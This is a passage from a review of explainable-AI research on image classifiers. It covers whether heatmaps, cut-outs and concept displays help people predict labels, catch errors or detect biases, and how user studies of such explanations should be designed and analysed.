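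These results show that sketches communicate an expression quickly, but not that they communicate how the network recognised it. Zhang and colleagues describe the sketch as a rationalisation, produced partly by components outside the original classifier, and note that participants weren't asked to predict what the AI would do. The procedure also pulls the sketch towards the network's label. If the network labelled a neutral face "angry", the system might draw an angrier face than the photograph shows, and the sketch would then seem to support the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether users could spot the AI's errors.

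### Confidence, and whether the reason recurs

Confidence is the easiest context to add, because the network already outputs it. A cut-out could come with the three highest-scoring labels for the whole photograph and the score for the visible regions alone. The score for the visible regions would show when the network doesn't recognise a cut-out that people do. Structured attention graphs show a score on every version of the picture, while SCOUT uses confidence only to sharpen its map and never shows users the number.

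It takes more work to find out whether the network gives a label for the same reason in other photographs. A user who sees snow in one cut-out doesn't know whether the classifier generally relies on snow or only did so once. Looking through many cut-outs can answer this if the user notices the pattern. CRAFT finds recurring patterns automatically because it starts from many images with the same label. Using Concept Relevance Propagation, Achtibat and colleagues found that a network relied on an irrelevant feature in one photograph, then looked for other labels that used the same feature map. This kind of search lets a developer estimate how far a fault extends, which no explanation of a single photograph can show.

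### The cost of adding context

Every addition makes the explanation less minimal, which can make it slower to use or less clear. Students took longer to answer questions with structured attention graphs than with heatmaps. Those who saw only the sufficient regions were faster but got fewer questions right. In the study of the black border, participants rated Concept Relevance Propagation the least clear of the five displays, and Achtibat and colleagues suspect that it gave some people too much to take in.

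Even small additions can make a display harder to read. Zhang and colleagues limited their strokes to two levels of darkness because three or more looked messy in pilot tests. They also showed ten people with no clinical training sketches drawn over photographs of skin lesions. One participant said the lines were more complex than a simple outline and took time to understand, though others found they drew attention to irregular borders.

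A display that feels clear isn't necessarily more informative. Participants judged the border most accurately with the display they found least clear, so a developer who chose the one users found clearest would have rejected the one that helped most. Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident in their answers, at about 77 per cent, although their accuracy was close to chance.

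A richer display may be easier to use if people can choose what to look at. When Shitole and colleagues removed the option to click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph, students took longer and got fewer questions right, although they still did better than students with heatmaps. A cut-out could similarly show the rival label, the alternative regions or the recurring concepts only when the user asks for them.

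## Does seeing the decisive regions help people judge the classifier?

Someone who recognises a teapot from its spout has learned something about the photograph, but may be no better at judging the classifier. Judging a classifier can mean any of four tasks:

- predicting which label the network will give
- noticing when a label is wrong
- finding a systematic bias, such as labelling animals by the snow behind them
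- deciding when to rely on the network.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of bird labels, counted separately how often participants chose the bird's true species and how often they chose the network's label. It did so because a participant who names the bird correctly when the network got it wrong has failed to predict the network's label.

Heatmaps help most reliably with finding biases. They help much less with noticing wrong labels, and they often make people more likely to accept a label, whether or not it is right. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of these, 55 per cent found a benefit in at least one condition, 70 per cent found no effect in at least one, and 30 per cent found that heatmaps made people do worse. These percentages are only a rough guide, because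 the review did not exclude weak studies and barely half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

### How people interpret a heatmap

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people think about a classifier much as they think about another person. They start by assuming that it will give the label they would give. When they see a heatmap, they compare it with the region they would have marked to justify each possible label, and move towards the label that fits better. The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

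P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e the heatmap and c a label, and the sum runs over all the labels under consideration. P(c | x) is how likely the viewer thinks it is, before seeing the heatmap, that the network answered c. The other factor depends on the fit:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, e_c))]

Here e_c is the region the viewer would have marked for c. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. λ sets how much a mismatch counts.

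Suppose a viewer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the network labelled a photograph "teapot" and a 20 per cent chance that it chose "coffeepot". She would mark the spout for "teapot" and the body for "coffeepot". The heatmap highlights the body, so its similarity is 0.3 to her teapot region and 0.8 to her coffeepot region. With λ = 4, seeing the heatmap multiplies her odds on "coffeepot" by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, which raises her belief in "coffeepot" from 20 to 65 per cent.

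If the network did answer "coffeepot", the heatmap has helped her. But the network may have answered "teapot" because the body was too round for a coffeepot. That would be a good reason, but the heatmap would have misled her because it wasn't the reason she would have used. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that heatmaps would help people less, or even harm them, when a network is right for unfamiliar reasons. In the formula, only the difference between the two similarities matters, so an unfamiliar reason that fits both labels equally badly would do no harm, and the viewer would stay at 80 per cent.

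To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which the network ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels they thought the network had given. The choices were the true label and either the network's wrong answer or, if the network was right, a label it often confused with the true one. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and 46 also saw heatmaps. Another 137 people drew the regions they considered important, 65 for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives.

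Without heatmaps, people chose the true label 73 per cent of the time, as they would if they expected the network to agree with them. Heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong but lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right, and they made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs. The formula's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86). Some of that agreement comes from the prior, which was the average answer of the group without heatmaps, but the full formula predicted answers significantly better than the prior alone.

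The drawings are a weak point because people were asked for a reason for only one of the two labels. For the alternative label, they were told to enclose what "the robot" had attended to, but for the true label they were told just to enclose the object. The mix of photographs also favoured heatmaps, because the network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If the same effects held for a network that is right four times in five, the average gain from heatmaps would be less than half a percentage point.

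### Predicting the label

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed the test later used for CRAFT, in which people predict a network's labels for new images. They no longer see explanations at that point, so they must have learned a rule that carries over. The experiment had 1,150 participants, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. They studied five images at a time and took a seven-image test after each of three rounds. Averaged over the three tests, their accuracy was:

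| Shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

The network for huskies and wolves relied on the background. Non-experts found the leaves hard to tell apart, but the network had learned to do it. An ordinary ImageNet network often confused the two kinds of fox, and none of the six heatmap methods significantly helped people predict which label it would choose.

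Colin and colleagues investigated why the heatmaps didn't help people with the fox task. The fox heatmaps were no less faithful than the others, measured by how far the score fell when the highlighted pixels were removed, and they were no more complicated. But the highlighted parts of the two foxes looked very similar, so knowing which regions the network used gave people little idea of what it responded to. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, and the fox task differed from the other two in several ways.

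People can sometimes predict a network's answer from heatmaps without knowing the labels. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph of a bird with four Grad-CAM heatmaps, one for each of four species, without the species' names. Participants picked the heatmap for the network's answer 69 per cent of the time when the network was right and 54 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 48 and 36 per cent.

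Leaving out the species names stops people from using what they already know about birds, but it also prevents the comparison that Yang and colleagues describe, because people can't imagine which region they would mark for an unnamed species. These results may therefore underestimate what a user who knows the labels could do.

### Noticing wrong labels

The same participants tried to pick the heatmap for the bird's true species. They succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly, but only 26 per cent of the time when it had not, about the same as guessing. So when the network made a mistake, people could often tell which label it had predicted but not which was correct.

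In another of the HIVE experiments, participants saw one heatmap at a time and judged whether the network was right. They believed 72 per cent of its correct bird labels and 67 per cent of its wrong ones, a small gap which shows that they could hardly tell right from wrong labels. Kim and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias caused by explanations, but the experiment had no group without heatmaps, so we don't know how many wrong labels people would have believed anyway.

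Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject labels that the network ResNet-34 gave to photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the network's confidence score and a few examples of the labelled class. Some also saw a heatmap, others saw the three most similar training photographs with that label, and a control group saw neither. A third of the test images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had been altered almost invisibly to make the network fail.

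| Additional explanation | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Heatmaps made little difference on ImageNet. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbations or similar photographs than with no explanation. All the dog scores were also below the score of about 67 per cent that someone would get by rejecting every label.

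The results look better for heatmaps if the unaltered images are weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. The network alone, with a program accepting its labels above a fixed confidence score, was then 81 per cent accurate. People who saw the confidence score reached 85 per cent, and the best heatmap group reached 89 per cent. But Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps of the network made people accept more labels. This raises accuracy when most labels are right, even if people are no better at spotting the wrong ones. People who saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier also beat the network alone by at least 6 points.

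For dog breeds, the network alone scored 81 per cent with the same weighting. People who saw the confidence score did worse, with or without a heatmap. Most participants knew too little about dogs to correct the network, and a heatmap over a dog's body can't supply that knowledge.

Even a perfectly attentive viewer may find little in a heatmap that reveals a classifier's mistake. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human participants. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then examined about 300,000 decisions per network at that hospital and at hospitals in California and Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest, relative to the area the chest occupied.

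If this measure were useful, correct findings of disease should have more concentrated heatmaps than false alarms. When the convolutional network's correct findings were randomly paired with its false alarms, the correct finding had the more concentrated heatmap in 48 per cent of pairs at the original hospital, slightly below chance, and 62 per cent in Hanoi. The network's confidence was higher for the correct finding in 65 and 69 per cent of pairs, respectively. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point. In Hanoi it made the detector worse, because more concentrated heatmaps had been associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital.

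A radiologist would check more than whether a heatmap falls on the chest, so experts might still be able to spot errors from finer details. But the result shows that a heatmap in a plausible location can be a poor sign that the label is correct, and that a rule learned at one hospital can fail at another.

### Finding a bias

The evidence that heatmaps help is much stronger when people are judging whether a classifier has learned a bad rule. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy on huskies and wolves by 21 percentage points. Müller found that the evidence of benefits was most consistent for this kind of task. In interviews, professional developers said they used heatmaps to form and test hypotheses about what a network relied on. In other experiments, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more likely to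 recommend a sound one.

Whether heatmaps help people judge a classifier depends on the kind of fault it has. In one of the reviewed studies, they helped people judge networks that relied on a coincidental feature such as the background. They didn't help with networks that had learned from wrongly labelled examples or whose internal weights had been scrambled, and participants tended to ignore the heatmaps and look only at the labels. Heatmaps also have drawbacks for experts, as some developers stopped looking for further faults once they had found one that seemed to explain a few examples.

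Finding a fault may not be enough to make a better decision. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gave people with machine-learning experience two tasks. In one, they chose between a network trained to detect trains and buses and another that had mistakenly learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer. Some participants saw real heatmaps, and others saw an artificial "oracle" heatmap designed to reveal the answer.

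| Heatmaps, shown in training and test | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Judging from the percentages, each group had only five to seven people, so the study could have missed even a large benefit of heatmaps for choosing a network.

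The participants' descriptions are more informative. Of those shown the oracle heatmaps, 42 per cent mentioned that one network mistook other vehicles for trains or buses, compared with 17 per cent of those without heatmaps, yet their choices were not significantly better. In the blurring task, real heatmaps seemed to distract people from a simple pattern. Blurring a photograph rarely changed the network's answer if it had found no train or bus in the original. Five of the six people without heatmaps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with real heatmaps did. Some of the others proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour.

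### Do these results apply to cut-outs?

Nearly everyone in these experiments could see the whole photograph. A cut-out shown beside the photograph is similar to a heatmap with only two levels, so most of the results should apply to it. The results may not apply to a cut-out shown alone, because people then can't see the rest of the photograph.

The findings on bias probably carry over best, and hiding the husky may even draw more attention to the snow. But the threshold may remove the snow too if the classifier relied mostly on the animal.

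The failure with the foxes should also occur with cut-outs, since they don't show which property of a region mattered either. In Wang and Vasconcelos's warbler experiment, people learned more from selected regions than from whole photographs. This is only partly encouraging, because SCOUT had picked those regions to contrast the two species.

The theory of Yang and colleagues applies to cut-outs only if the viewer also has the photograph, because she needs it to form her own opinion of the label and decide which region she would have marked. Even then, a small cut-out could be a problem. For two simple masks, the theory's similarity measure is the shared area divided by the square root of the product of the two areas. If a viewer would mark the whole teapot, which covers 45 per cent of the picture, and the cut-out shows a piece of it covering 5 per cent of the picture, the similarity is a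 third. A very small sufficient region would then fit every label poorly and barely change her mind.

Results on noticing errors are the least likely to carry over to cut-outs, because participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues could check each label against the photograph, which someone with only a cut-out can't do. However, an unrecognisable cut-out might be a sign that the label is wrong. In the 2019 pilot, participants failed to recognise the object in 19 of 78 trials with a correct label and 22 of 27 with a wrong one. Suppose a classifier is right 80 times in 100, and its user rejects every label whose cut-out she can't recognise. At the pilot's rates, she would reject about 16 of the 20 wrong labels, but also about 20 of the 80 correct ones.

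This would be a useful filter, but the pilot is weak evidence for it because it probably included only four cut-outs with wrong labels. The calculation also assumes that viewers don't mistake the fragment for the object named by the wrong label. The filter would reject correct labels whenever the network can use regions that mean nothing to people. An experiment could test the filter directly by asking people to accept or reject labels after seeing only the cut-outs.

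Müller doubts that cut-outs shown alone have much practical use. The choice of heatmap method made the most difference in studies where people had to classify the cut-outs, but she considers that task suitable only for laboratory comparisons, since users can normally see the whole image.

### Trust and justified reliance

Trust is a willingness to accept the classifier's labels. Reliance is justified when a person accepts the right labels and rejects the wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90 per cent of the right labels and 90 per cent of the wrong ones trusts the classifier a lot but can't tell when it is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that clinicians can also do harm by trusting too little and dismissing good advice, as well as by following bad advice.

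Many studies measure only trust or satisfaction. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand the decision and made them trust the classification. These ratings don't show whether the trust was deserved, and neither do the higher trust ratings for human cut-outs in the 2019 pilot or participants' preference for MorphoSHAP.

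People can prefer explanations that don't help them judge a classifier, or that even make their judgements worse. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 people which of two explanations was better. For images, they chose similar training examples 90 per cent of the time when these were an option. Yet in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, similar examples helped people judge ImageNet labels but made them worse at judging dog breeds. Participants in the HIVE experiments said they would choose a network without explanations over one with them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, even though the explanations had barely helped them recognise errors.

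Explanations that look human deserve particular caution. If people compare a heatmap with one they would have drawn themselves, a close match will make them expect the network to give the same answer they would, whatever it relied on. Müller describes a study in which well-placed heatmaps led people to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong. Distorting the heatmaps generally affected performance less than one might expect.

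Research with doctors shows a similar gap. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies with clinicians in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). Heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of a system but had an unclear effect on their decisions. The evidence was somewhat better for explanations that used examples or concepts, though the reviewers call the research overall methodologically fragile.

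In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave heatmaps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques tested. One objected that a heatmap showed where the system was looking but not how confident it was. Others said that it highlighted the most obvious anatomy but not the areas in between, where surgery is most dangerous.

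A heatmap can still help with an individual case if it highlights something the user knows how to interpret. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, the system correctly identified Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, from a photograph of a person's face. The heatmap highlighted the eyes, and a medical expert said this drew attention to their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome. Participants who saw explanations improved their diagnosis more than those who saw only the system's answer, and were more confident. The researchers picked this photograph because the difference was large, so it doesn't show how often heatmaps help.

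Confidence did no harm here because the system was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. In three of those 11, some clinicians still relied on the system too much, particularly when they found the explanations reassuring or were short of time.

A misleading heatmap is less risky for someone auditing a classifier than for a doctor with one X-ray. An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on snow can collect photographs of huskies on grass and check whether the labels change. If the heatmap was misleading, the auditor has wasted some work. The doctor has no such test and may act on the answer at once.

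For that doctor, the network's confidence is a better guide than the heatmap, though still a weak one. Chapagai and colleagues tested a convolutional network whose disease findings in Hanoi were false alarms 57 per cent of the time. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that share to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50 per cent. At the original hospital, selecting findings by their heatmaps slightly raised the share of false alarms.

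## How should a user study of such explanations be designed?

A user study can only support claims about what its participants did. If they named objects, the study measured recognition, even if the researchers wanted to know whether people understood the network. Researchers therefore need to decide first what they want to find out, because much of the design depends on it.

### Three levels of evaluation

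Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluations test real users on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluations test people, often without special training, on a simpler task that keeps the essential part of the real one.
- Functionally-grounded evaluations involve no people and use a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

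The 2019 pilot was human-grounded, while insertion and deletion scores are functionally grounded proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly when experiments with people have already validated them, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. Running a cut-out through the network directly tests whether the region is sufficient, and becomes a proxy only if someone uses the result to argue that people will understand the cut-out.

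For human-grounded studies, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest tasks such as choosing the better of two explanations, working out what change would make the network give a different answer, and predicting the network's output, which they call "forward simulation". Prabhakaran and colleagues also call their recognition task forward simulation, but they asked participants for the image's correct class, not the label the network gave it.

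### Which task for which claim?

Four tasks are common in studies of recognition:

| Task | What success shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Free naming | The person can say what the object is without any hints. | Someone has to decide which answers count as correct. |
| Matching to a label | The person can tell that the cut-out fits a given label. | The result depends on how similar the wrong labels are. |
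| Choice from a list | The person can pick the best label of those offered. | The list gives hints and allows lucky guesses. |
| Gradual reveal | The person needs a certain amount of the picture. | An early wrong guess may influence later ones. |

Free naming is the most direct test of the pilot's claim that cut-outs keep the essential parts of an object. The researchers need rules for which answers to accept, for example whether "jug" counts for a teapot or "dog" for a beagle. They should write these rules before seeing any answers, and have two people apply them without knowing which kind of cut-out each answer came from.

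Matching is closer to everyday use, because a user normally sees the label along with the explanation. The wrong labels must be plausible, or participants can answer by exclusion, as they could in Müller and colleagues' first experiment. Gradual reveal gives more information per photograph than a single right or wrong answer, and it can show which missing region participants needed to recognise the image. Schuessler and Weiß planned to use it after their pilot for that reason.

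None of these tasks tests whether someone understands the network.

### Correcting for guessing

Someone who chooses among four labels at random will be right a quarter of the time. Suppose people recognise the object in a share r of trials and guess at random among k options in the rest. The share of correct answers, p, is then r + (1 − r)/k. Solving for r gives the usual correction:

r = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

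It changes how three of the results in earlier sections compare:

| Result | Options | Correct answers | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, MorphoSHAP | 4 labels | 89.7% | 86.3% |
| Müller and colleagues, Grad-CAM, second experiment | match or no match | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| Schuessler and Weiß, correct labels | free naming | 75.6% | about 75.6% |

Free naming needs almost no correction for guessing because a random guess is very unlikely to be right. Before correction, the matching result is 12 percentage points better than the pilot's, but afterwards the two are practically equal. This doesn't show that the cut-outs were equally good, because the photographs, the visible areas and the participants were different.

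The formula assumes that people either recognise the object or know nothing about it, but participants often have partial knowledge. A person who sees fur, for example, may be able to rule out two of four labels and will then guess correctly half the time. If everyone who failed to recognise the object could do this, the corrected rate for MorphoSHAP would be 79 per cent instead of 86.

A "not sure" option, which Prabhakaran and colleagues offered, complicates the correction in the other direction. People who choose it have given up their chance of a lucky guess, so the formula subtracts too much. If w is the share of trials with a wrong label, leaving out the "not sure" answers, a better estimate is:

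r = p − w/(k − 1)

If nobody chose "not sure", this gives the same 86.3 per cent as before. If everyone who failed to recognise the object chose "not sure", w is zero and the rate stays at 89.7 per cent. The true value depends on how many people chose "not sure", so researchers should report that number.

Dropping "unsure" answers is worse. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested whether people could judge a model's answers about pictures they couldn't see, and excluded "unsure" responses before calculating accuracy. Under this rule, a cut-out would score 100 per cent if nine people in ten answered "unsure" and the tenth got it right.

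Tasks with few options also need more trials, because lucky guesses add noise. If the true recognition rate is 76 per cent, a choice among four labels needs about 1.4 times as many trials as free naming to measure it with the same precision, and a yes-or-no match needs about 2.3 times as many.

### Controls

A recognition rate means little without something to compare it with. Each of the following controls tests a different alternative explanation for the result:

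| Control | What participants see | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random regions | regions of equal area, chosen by chance | Almost any fragment would have been enough. |
| Whole photograph | everything | The object was hard to recognise anyway. |
| Human-made cut-outs | regions that other people chose | No selection of this size could have done better. |
| Grey outline | the same regions, filled with plain grey | The shape of the regions gives the object away. |
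| Placebo explanation | a display unrelated to the decision | Any explanation would have had the same effect. |

Random regions should match the real cut-out in the number of separate pieces as well as in area, because solid regions seem easier to recognise than scattered ones. If the object is small, most random regions will show only background, so a method can beat them just by finding the object. A second set of random regions, taken only from the object, would test whether the method finds the object's most informative parts.

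Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-produced explanations an important baseline. To create them, researchers should ask several volunteers per photograph to choose regions that would let a stranger name the object.

The grey outline matters most for methods that follow visible edges. If MorphoSHAP selects the face of a clock, the cut-out's round shape can suggest a clock even without the hands. The experimenters should also test the network on the grey outlines, because a mask's shape alone can be enough for it to predict the label.

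### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information about the decision. The idea comes from a psychology experiment in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier whether she could go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

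Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty explanations affect trust, using a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty ones, for example that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Trust ratings were mostly higher with either kind of explanation than with none. The app recommended salad for lunch, and four people in each explanation group chose it, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

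With ten people per group, this is only weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as four against none about 9 per cent of the time. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found no such effect in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, where people judged whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI, and participants tended to follow their own intuition.

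A study needs a placebo explanation to find out whether placebos increase trust in its own setting, even if they don't always do so. Eiband and colleagues argue that researchers can attribute an effect to an explanation's content only if they have compared it with a placebo. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, who studied how explanations affect adolescents' trust in an e-learning system, also recommend placebo baselines. But *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that very few studies of explainable AI use them. It also describes a result from chess puzzles, where people who received useful explanations did significantly better on tests than those who received placebos. Test performance may therefore distinguish useful explanations from placebos when trust ratings don't.

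A believable placebo is hard to make for images. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) made placebos for energy forecasts by swapping the written explanations of different cases. Viewers would soon notice that swapped cut-outs came from other photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a better option, a map of the areas that stand out visually, computed from the image without using the network. These areas often belong to the main object, so the map can look like a sensible explanation. They could also overlap with the regions the network used, so researchers should measure how often they do.

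A study can also vary how accurate the explanation is. If people use the content of an explanation, their predictions should get worse as it becomes less accurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict a simulated AI's labels for time series from heatmaps that overlapped with the decisive stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. They had 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it. This design works only if the researchers know what the AI relied on. Otherwise, they should at least check how faithful the explanations are before recruiting anyone. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), warns that studies without this check may measure only a placebo effect.

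### Cut-outs that explain a wrong label

When the network's label is wrong, the study should score answers separately against the true object and the network's label. If the network labelled a mug "bucket", scoring only against the true object would treat the answer "bucket" the same as a blank. Some mugs look like buckets, so the study also needs a baseline for how often people answer "bucket", which it can get by showing random regions of the same photograph.

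The correctly and wrongly labelled photographs also have to be equally difficult. One way is to ask a separate group to name the complete photographs, and then pair correctly and wrongly labelled ones that the group named about equally well. A better way is to use the same photograph twice, with one network that labels it correctly and another that doesn't, so that each cut-out explains a label that a network actually gave. Because the networks differ, each should be the correct one for half of the photographs.

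### Many answers from one person

How much evidence several answers from one person provide depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person gives m answers, the design effect is:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by D gives the number of independent trials that would estimate the average equally well. The pilot had 15 people with seven trials each. If ρ was 0.1, a modest value, then D was 1.6, and the 105 trials estimated the average about as well as 66 independent trials would.

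Answers about the same picture are also related, since some cut-outs are hard for everyone. The pilot had 14 cut-outs with an average of 7.5 viewers each. If ρ for cut-outs was 0.3, D was 2.95 and the 105 trials gave about as much information as 36 independent trials. Neither value of ρ is known for the pilot, but differences between pictures could easily matter more than differences between people.

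The design effect applies to an average, such as the overall recognition rate. When each person sees both kinds of cut-out, differences in skill affect both rates and partly cancel out in the difference between them. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, note that correlation within a person can make each rate less certain but the difference more certain. This is a good reason to show every participant every kind of cut-out, as long as nobody sees the same photograph twice.

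A mixed model takes both kinds of relatedness into account. If P is the probability of a correct answer, the simplest version is:

log[P/(1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × display + u(person) + v(photograph)

Here β₁ is the effect of the display, u is how skilled a person is, and v is how easy a photograph is. The model estimates how widely u and v vary instead of treating every answer as independent evidence. A fuller version also lets the effect of the display vary between photographs. With only four wrong-label cut-outs, such a model's estimate of the effect would rightly be very uncertain. Lukassen and colleagues used a model of this kind for 2,730 judgements about 60 forecasts, with a term for each forecast.

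The researchers should register their hypotheses, main measure, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. Schuessler and Weiß wrote that they reported only significant results because their paper was short, so readers can't tell how many other comparisons they made. *VisionLogic* (2025) excluded anyone who got the last test image in a session wrong, since that image also appeared in a set of examples that participants could still consult. A rule like this is fair if researchers choose it in advance, but they could also choose one later because it improves the result.

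### The follow-up with Peeky and Stretchy

Schuessler and Weiß put much of this into practice in a later study with Sixt and others. They tested whether explanations help people find a network's biases better than looking at its inputs and outputs does. The researchers needed to know the biases themselves to test this, so they made their own images with a program called Two4Two.

The images show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. In a narrow range in between, the two animals are equally likely, so the legs don't distinguish them. Sixt and colleagues added two biases. In this ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped the network when the legs didn't. Outside that range, Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies round ones, but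 block shape added no information within it. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

A biased set of images doesn't guarantee a biased network. Sixt and colleagues therefore changed one attribute at a time and recorded the effect on the network, which was 96.7 per cent accurate. Changing the legs reversed its answer in 41.7 per cent of cases, colour in 7.1 per cent, block shape in 3.9 per cent and background in 2.6 per cent. Although the figures for shape and background are similar, shape pushed the score in a fairly consistent direction, while the effect of the background was random.

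Each participant saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a plain grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the network's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactuals were rows in which a program altered one animal step by step to change the network's score.
- The concepts were rows of example images with highlighted regions that had activated the same learned pattern.

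Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. A first study, with 50 people and only the baseline, checked that the task was hard enough. Of the 43 whose answers Sixt and colleagues kept, 86 per cent correctly said that the legs mattered but only 49 per cent noticed the colour. The main study had 240 people, 80 per display, and they kept 192:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
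|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the plain grid overall. They helped people find the colour bias but made more of them think the background mattered. The program had changed the background very slightly along with the relevant attributes, and some participants noticed.

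People who saw concepts did much worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the display misled them. Someone who answered "relevant" every time would have scored 60 per cent. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One complained that if the legs had mattered, only the legs should have been highlighted, but every image had at least the whole animal highlighted.

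A cut-out of the animal, which Sixt and colleagues did not test, would have the same problem, because the colour, the block shape and the legs all occupy the same part of the picture. At best, people could learn from it that the background didn't matter.

Sixt and colleagues took unusually thorough precautions. They ran more than ten pilot studies and registered both experiments. Participants watched three tutorial videos, had to pass comprehension tests, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Because the animals were invented, nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In the pilots, participants said a network was fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the popular measure of asking whether they would deploy a network reveals little about what they have understood.

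The main study, by Sixt and colleagues, excluded people whose written answers suggested a serious misunderstanding. This removed 9 of the 80 people with the baseline, 18 with counterfactuals and 21 with concepts. If the harder displays caused the misunderstandings, the exclusions made those displays look better than they were, which would strengthen the finding that the baseline compared well with them. A more basic weakness is that all 240 people judged the same network, so the result may not hold for other networks.

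The whole project cost about £5,000. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one new kind of explanation with the baseline would cost about £1,400.

### Can models stand in for participants?

Language models that accept images could do such a study in minutes, and several groups have tested whether their answers match people's. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), language models reproduced most of one user study's conclusions, but results varied between models. *ConSim* (2025) used models as simulated users to compare explanations on a much larger scale, but says that this does not replace studies with people.

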